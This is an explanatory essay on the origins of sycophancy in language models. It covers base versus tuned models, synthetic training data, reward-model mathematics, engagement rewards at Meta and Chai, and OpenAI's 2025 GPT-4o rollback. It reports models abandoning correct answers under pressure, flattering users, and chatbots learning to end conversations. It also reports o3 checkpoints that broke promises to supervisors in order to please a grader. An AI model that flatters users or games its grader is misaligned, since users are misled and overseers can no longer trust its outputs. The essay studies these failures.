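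Base models' answers are also less firm, so any pressure changes more of them. Yao and colleagues allow for this by comparing equally firm answers, whereas SycEval's rate combines the effects of both firmness and influence. The studies also differ in scoring. Yang and colleagues had a model grade free-form answers to mathematical and medical questions. They did not use a neutral follow-up to measure how often a base model would have changed a correct answer anyway, so some of the changes they counted may reflect the ordinary instability of a model never trained to hold a conversation.

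A second conflict is harder to resolve. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, put misleading cues into multiple-choice prompts for five families of models. The cues included a suggested answer, irrelevant arguments and worked examples with wrong labels. Four of the five base models almost never followed them. In OLMo-2, the cues flipped 5.3% of known answers in the base model and 57.7% after instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this susceptibility is largely shaped by later training rather than pretraining.

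Yao and colleagues suggest that their measure detects influence that a count of flips would miss. But the findings still conflict when flips are counted. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, base models flipped more often than finished models when a suggestion came with the question, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the reverse.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is how the base models were prompted. Gupta and colleagues could count only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. For the suggested-answer cue on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that left 971 questions for the finished Llama-3.1 and 159 for its base model. Yet Yao and colleagues measured almost the same MMLU accuracy for the two, 67% and 64%, so the base model apparently knew many answers that it failed to give in Gupta and colleagues' format. It may have mostly repeated one letter, which would make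 it seldom right and rarely affected by hints. That is only a guess, but it makes the near-zero rates doubtful. Gupta and colleagues' analysis of the models' internal activity also supports Yao and colleagues to some extent. A suggested answer left a clear trace in the base models' activity even though it rarely changed what they wrote, while the other cues left almost none.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that under mild doubt Gemma-3-4B abandoned 41% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 52%. Yao and colleagues cite this as a result about base models, but the models may already have been trained as assistants. In Genadi and colleagues' results, "base" means a model before any intervention on its internal activity, and their sample reply begins like a trained assistant's: "You are absolutely correct to question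 me! My apologies".

Yao and colleagues also report work by Viktor Moskvoretskii and others, who found that a sycophancy direction appears very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and carries over to the finished model. This shows that the model can represent sycophancy long before anyone trains it to be an assistant. A model trained on novels and internet arguments presumably has to represent flatterers to predict what they write. Later training could then strengthen this existing pattern.

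### Sycophancy inherited from other models

Developers of open models usually have other models write many of their training examples, and a model trained on those examples can pick up the tendencies of the models that wrote them.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 with 11 objections that named no alternative answer, using 1,000 questions that all their models had first answered correctly. The model gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. On this measure, most of the sycophancy came from preference training, contrary to Yang and colleagues' general conclusion. In Tülu 3 the rate fell slightly at the same stage, as Yao and colleagues also found.

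For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. They assumed the larger model's answer would be better instead of having a person or grading model compare the two. This is a reasonable, inexpensive way to teach quality, but Qwen3-32B also capitulated 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so training on these pairs also rewards capitulation.

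To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of capitulation accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With the original pair, the student capitulated 35% of the time. When they kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

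Nothing in the data looks sycophantic. Only 4% of the examples contain more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of those. Preferred answers did not agree with users more often than rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 11% of the time. Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the behaviour, which made almost no difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a developer reading the examples would not notice it.

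Instruction tuning can also teach sycophancy, though apparently less efficiently. When Blank and colleagues trained the model to imitate the preferred answers without showing it the rejected ones, capitulation rose by less than half as much as when it saw both. They studied only models of seven or eight billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, so the same may not hold for flattery, which a model could more easily learn by imitation.

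Models can inherit sycophancy from other assistants even before instruction tuning. Qwen2.5 was the only base model that followed Gupta and colleagues' cues as readily as a finished assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they can't test it, and a base model that has seen assistant-like text may also cope better with their prompts. Yang and colleagues report that OLMo 3's training data before instruction tuning included reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Tülu 3's instruction examples turned into plain text. The web now contains many chatbot conversations that people have posted, so even a developer who adds no synthetic data will probably collect some. None of these studies measured how much sycophancy a base model learns from such text.

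### Open models as a test of incentives

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, made OLMo and Tülu, and Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, made SmolLM3. Neither organization tuned these models to keep paying users coming back. The final models still sided with the user on 92% to 94% of the Perez questions and validated people in 61% to 89% of replies to requests for advice. The validation rate averaged about 75%, close to the 72% that Cheng and colleagues found across eleven models that included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini.

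So a developer can produce a very sycophantic assistant without an engagement incentive of its own. This counts against the strong claim that models flatter people only because companies decide they should. In the earlier invented example, these models belong in the row without an engagement incentive, and their rates of sycophancy are far from zero.

The similar scores of open and commercial models don't show that incentives add nothing, because the open models were trained partly on the commercial models' output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizeable part of the instruction data. The instruction sets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also include WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT flattered people because OpenAI wanted them to return, a non-profit that trained on its answers could reproduce the flattery without sharing the motive.

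The source of the data may matter. In Tülu 3's instruction data, OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, scored lowest on the sycophancy direction, and No Robots, another dataset written by people, also scored below average. Yang and colleagues also scored a set of human replies from Reddit, which scored far lower than any model's instruction or preference data. But people also write more plainly than chatbots do, and the measure responds to the word "pleased", so it may be picking up this difference in style.

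PaLM and the models that Perez and colleagues tested predate the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't have learned to agree with people from ChatGPT transcripts. If the results from these models are sound, some opinion-matching comes from ordinary human writing, in which people who describe their politics usually go on to express opinions that fit. But nostalgebraist did not find opinion-matching in OpenAI's base models of a similar age, which suggests that it depends on the mix of text or on details of training.

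There is no such clean case here for capitulation or for validating people who ask for advice. Both increase after the base stage, when the open models learn from data that commercial assistants helped to write. Even if that data explained the whole increase, the original cause would still be unclear, because the commercial assistants could have acquired the habit as easily from raters who liked being agreed with as from a company's wish to keep its customers.

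## How training on preferences amplifies agreement

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that preference training could produce models whose answers appeal to raters but are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for evidence of this in commercial assistants and in human ratings. Later work on this explanation builds on their findings.

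"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the real author when asked.

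All five assistants had been through pretraining, instruction tuning and training on human feedback, so a behaviour they share could come from any of these stages. Human feedback is a plausible cause, and the ratings people gave are better evidence of its role than the shared behaviour is.

### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 choices from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

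Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs when the answers' other features were equal. Matching those beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted their choices, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the same tendency in three datasets and separated cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it was not. A grading model placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

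| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since raters should favour an answer that confirms a true claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

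Chatbot Arena is an exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where it does the most harm. This may be because they are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia suggest that a rater may favour agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief, or because the rater does share it and thinks the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings. The row for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but Chatbot Arena's overall figure is no higher than HH-RLHF's, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

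### From choices to scores

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ to the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. An answer that scores one unit higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores two units higher has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. So if raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time, an ideal reward model will score the agreeing answer one unit higher.

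For a prompt that contains a false belief, Shapira and colleagues consider every pairing of an answer that agrees with the belief and an answer that corrects it. They define the raters' bias as the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}$$

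If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average score precisely when $B$ is positive. If the fit is imperfect, a large enough $B$ still guarantees them a higher average score.

Counting wins is not enough to find the sign of $B$, because a few agreeing answers that raters firmly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. Agreeing answers win most comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so they score slightly lower on average.

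A reward model can also favour agreement when raters judge answers correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It would then also give high scores to answers that confirm false claims. Shapira and colleagues' theory excludes this possibility because it assumes unlimited data about every prompt, but real reward models have to generalise from a limited set of comparisons.

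Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually lost to corrections that also explained why the user was wrong, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

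The 95% figure overstates how strongly the reward model prefers sycophantic answers. The corrections in that comparison gave no details, so the reward model may have favoured the sycophantic answers because they were fuller. Sharma and colleagues had also selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another Anthropic reward model. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, although it also uses these selected answers.

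Human raters did somewhat better than chance but had a similar weakness. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. They may have been unable to tell which answer was true. A rater who doesn't enjoy flattery can therefore still reward it, and collecting more ratings from non-experts would not necessarily help.

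### From scores to a changed model

Once it has a reward model, the developer trains the assistant to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. For an idealised version of this training, the best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

$\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score, and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Preference training therefore reweights answers the model could already give. DPO has the same target distribution. The starting model, which Shapira and colleagues call the base policy, is normally the instruction-tuned checkpoint rather than a base model.

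Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\text{change in the rate of agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. In the last expression, $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. Training increases agreement when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and reduces it when $m_1$ is smaller. If the optimization is weak, the change is approximately $\beta\, p(1-p)$ times the *mean reward gap*, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. The sign of that gap then determines whether agreement rises or falls, and the gap comes from the raters' bias.

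With stronger optimization, average scores can be a poor guide to whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the remaining tenth, which are unusually charming, score 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, less than corrections. If they start at 30% of all answers, training at strength 0.1 reduces their share to about 29%, but training at strength 1 raises it to 71%, and nearly all of those are the charming ones. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect stronger training to reduce agreement.

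### How much depends on the starting model

In the simple case where all agreeing answers have the same score and all corrections score one unit less, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at strength $\beta = 1$. An agreement rate of 30% (odds of 0.43) would then rise to 54% (odds of 1.16).

| Starting rate | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
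| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

The same reward model at the same strength adds 24 percentage points to the first model's rate of agreement and fewer than 2 to the second's. So if a model is very sycophantic after preference training, the starting model may be a large part of the cause, even when most of the increase came during preference training. At strength 2, removing the reward gap would leave the first model agreeing 30% of the time, whereas replacing its starting model with the one that agrees 1% of the time would leave it at 6.9%. A low starting rate gives less protection under strong optimization, as the last column shows, and only an answer with zero starting probability could not be amplified at all.

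In log-odds, the contributions of the starting model and of preference training simply add up:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta \times \text{gap}$$

Log-odds let us compare how far different rounds of training push a model, so they look like the common measure that Sober said was missing in cases like the mortar and the bricks. But we can't use them to divide the final rate of sycophancy into shares, because a model with no sycophancy has log-odds of minus infinity, so the total distance to divide isn't finite.

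By the same arithmetic, the raters' measured 59% preference for the more agreeable answer corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. That would raise agreement from 30% to 38% at strength 1 and to 72% at strength 5. These figures are only illustrative, because the 59% covers valid and invalid claims together, but they show how a weak bias among raters could have a large effect on the model.

### What happens when developers optimize

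Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

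They then used best-of-N sampling, which meant drawing several answers to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers optimizes more strongly for the reward model's score without retraining the model. It made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

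That is what the theory predicts, but the test is not very demanding, since the same scores that defined the two groups of prompts also selected the answers. The test does show that the reward gap carries over between models, because Shapira and colleagues had measured the gap on answers from a different model. They also found that a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned version over the full set of prompts. So training can raise the overall rate of sycophancy even though the gap favours correction on most prompts. The gap may be larger where it favours agreement, for instance, or the model may be less certain on those prompts.

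Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects when they optimized answers using Claude 2's reward model. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or misattribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback became more biased toward users' opinions, and the model repeated their misattributions more often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and the researchers argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged it would have trained it out.

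In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred a truthful answer would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

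### Why open models often show little increase

Yang and colleagues found that preference training often adds little sycophancy in open models. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives a condition for an increase that many reward signals don't meet. If corrections score one unit higher than agreement, training at strength 1 reduces a 30% rate of agreement to 14%. Something similar may have happened in Tülu 3, where preference training made the model less likely to give in to bare objections.

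The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters. It is largest when a model agrees half the time and shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Instruction-tuned SmolLM3 already sided with the user on 92% of the Perez questions, so preference training had little room to raise its score. In Tülu 3, the score on the same questions rose from 85% to 92% during preference training. An equal shift in log-odds would take a model from 30% to about 47%, so comparing percentage points can make a late training stage look weaker than it is. This conversion is approximate because the theorem applies to one prompt at a time and these scores are averages over many.

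Human raters also played a smaller part in the open models than in the theory. About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs had no human ratings, but Blank and colleagues showed that those pairs still rewarded capitulation. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies to any reward that favours agreement, whatever its source, and they derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification.

In the theory, preference training changes the frequency of behaviour that an earlier stage made possible. None of this supports the view, popular among specialists, that preference training is the *primary* cause of sycophancy. Work on other traits is consistent with the theory. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) attributes many of the safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini, including a tendency to confuse dates, to instruction tuning, though it did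 not study sycophancy. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the frequency of some behaviours after instruction tuning helped predict their frequency after reinforcement learning, but it could still change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also included how much the reward favoured each behaviour. A related equation for the reward itself, fitted on one training run, predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

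### Pleasing the grader

Developers now often have a language model, rather than a person, grade answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics could reward sycophancy. They searched for values likely to make a grading model favour sycophantic answers and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained with emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The increase is small given that they chose the values for this purpose, but someone who only wanted a kind assistant could cause it by writing such a rubric.

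Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to work out what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

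A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. In 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints also sided with the grader over users or developers more than earlier ones did on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which makes it less likely that the later models had merely become more responsive to the documents.

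Training could cause sycophancy in this way even without commercial incentives. A model that has learned to please its grader will flatter users if it predicts that flattery scores well, even if no one at the company wants it to. It could just as easily become blunt if it predicts that the grader rewards corrections. Højmark and colleagues did not test flattery, but in their experiments the model often pleased the grader at the user's expense.

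The effect may also be limited to some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on OLMo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable problems and did not find the effect. OLMo 3 became much more likely to agree with users' political views during this stage, so the result counts against grader-pleasing as an explanation for that increase.

The variety of the training tasks might explain the difference between o3 and OLMo 3. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a simplified mathematical model, compares a habit of reasoning about the grader with skills useful for only one kind of task. If the habit helps somewhat and transfers well between tasks, each new kind of task reinforces it, and with enough variety it wins out over the specialised skills even if it was rare at the start. Agreeing with the user could spread the same way wherever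 graders like it, because it requires no knowledge of the subject. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. Nobody has yet tested whether more varied preference training makes models more sycophantic.

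## How user feedback and usage figures enter training

The effect of preference training depends partly on whose approval the scores measure. Customers, unlike paid raters, are deciding whether to keep using the product, so a company that trains a model on their reactions can pass its commercial aims on to the model.

User feedback and usage figures can influence a model in two ways. A company can turn customers' reactions into a reward during training, so that the model learns to give answers they like. Or it can train several candidate models and launch the one that customers rate highest or use most. A reward acts directly on the model's behaviour and may teach it habits that nobody foresaw, whereas a launch decision only selects among existing candidates. But a launch decision can favour flattery even if the company keeps customer feedback out of training, and if each update builds on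 the last model chosen, a slight preference for flattery can add up.

### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how both user feedback and usage figures shaped training for the Meta AI chatbot. Meta's researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply as a training signal, partly because hearts were linked to retention. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are only correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

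Users give a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of an assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and gave each version to a random group of users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
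|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The model got them by becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Meta chose heart reactions as a training signal because they were associated with return visits. But people often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, which Meta had not intended. It sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

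Han and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, and a cheerful model is not necessarily sycophantic. But they found that their reward model tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request. It might also score corrections of users lower for the same reason.

The researchers also proposed using the reward model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave, so Meta could use it to block a version likely to earn fewer. The researchers advise combining this check with others, because alone it would "over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". If a company uses the same signal as both a reward and a launch test, a model that has learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye will also do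 well on the test.

### Training for engagement at Chai

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, made engagement its stated goal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained reward models on user behaviour. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking, and another did so if the user did not regenerate the reply.

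The app then used a reward model to choose each reply by best-of-N sampling, usually from four drafts, without retraining the chatbot.

The best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. In a separate 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
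|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that figure to about 13%. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least, so a company that optimises for long conversations may get a different chatbot from one that optimises for return visits.

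Chai's results show that a company can turn usage records into a reward and keep more customers by doing so. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen replies were sycophantic. Engaging replies need not be, since a good villain in a role-playing app may hold users' attention better than a character who admires them.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The best-documented case linking user feedback to sycophancy is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

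The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

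OpenAI has not published the weights, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one unit above an agreeing answer, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer two units above the correction. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the total advantage of agreeing is

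$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

Corrections score higher than agreeing answers as long as user feedback has less than a third of the weight. If that weight, $w$, starts at 0.1 and two separate changes to the recipe each add 0.15, agreeing answers score 0.25 below corrections with either change alone, but 0.2 above them with both. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time. By the arithmetic of the previous section, after training at strength 5 it would agree 1% of the time with neither change, 11% with one and 54% with both. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see a much smaller increase than the two produce together, and would not see either increase without a test that measured sycophancy.

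### The version that won the A/B test

OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. It included evaluations of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and safety, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) note in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Their article, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

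Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off, did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these objections. It began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day.

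Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The A/B test may have missed the problem partly because it resembled the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned in training to earn thumbs-ups would probably earn them in the test too. Expert testing was the only check described in either account that detected the change without relying on whether users liked the answers.

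### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI's account and the Times investigation broadly agree, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried about tone and style and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, and the company's explanation understates how specific the warning was.

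The accounts also describe the A/B result differently. OpenAI says that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and mentions "usage patterns" only as one of the things its A/B tests record. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the result in terms of daily return, and report that by April 2025 the rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the product team. Liking an answer is at least some evidence that it was good, while returning daily is closer to what the company sells.

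OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH reached a simpler conclusion, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, makes a single explanation harder to accept. OpenAI described this late-March update as having "more balanced" behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had included it when he complained that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune during the backlash, also attributed the change to a series of updates. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal with HH, as its longer account implies, that signal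 can't explain why GG was sycophantic. In its shorter statement, however, OpenAI mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it ordinarily shapes its models, so GG may have learned from user feedback in some other form. Its sycophancy may also have come from instruction tuning or an ordinary reward model, as in the open models.

### Which failures were commercial

The mixture of rewards was a training failure. OpenAI's own rules prohibited sycophancy, but the training run still produced a sycophantic model. A non-profit that used the same thumbs-up data with the same weighting would presumably have got much the same model. The lack of a test for sycophancy was also a failure of method, because it left the engineers without a measurement that would have warned them.

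Commercial aims may have influenced both OpenAI's use of user ratings and its failure to test for sycophancy. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's shift toward user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and also greatly increased daily use, which someone who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. That is one anonymous description of internal figures, and the increase doesn't prove that OpenAI made the shift in order to raise use. OpenAI had another reason to use the ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Two years later, its launch process measured return visits but not sycophancy. These priorities look commercial, even if nobody decided against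 measuring sycophancy.

The launch is the best evidence that incentives played a part, because OpenAI could have avoided it without a better algorithm. The people whose job was to judge the model's tone had warned the company, but it gave more weight to figures indicating that users liked the model and came back more often.

The commercial incentive probably influenced OpenAI's decision, even if the people making it were sincerely trying to serve users, because an organisation with nothing to sell would have had less reason to make daily return a main measure in the first place. The decision could still be defended as an honest mistake about evidence. Many organisations would trust a controlled test over a few colleagues' impressions, and one with nothing to sell might have made the same choice. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company watches return rates because they show that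 ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

The rollback shows that commercial incentives can also work against sycophancy. HH had won on OpenAI's measures, but the company withdrew it within days because vocal users found the flattery ridiculous. People in an A/B test see one answer at a time and may enjoy a compliment, but on social media users could see ChatGPT giving everyone the same compliments.

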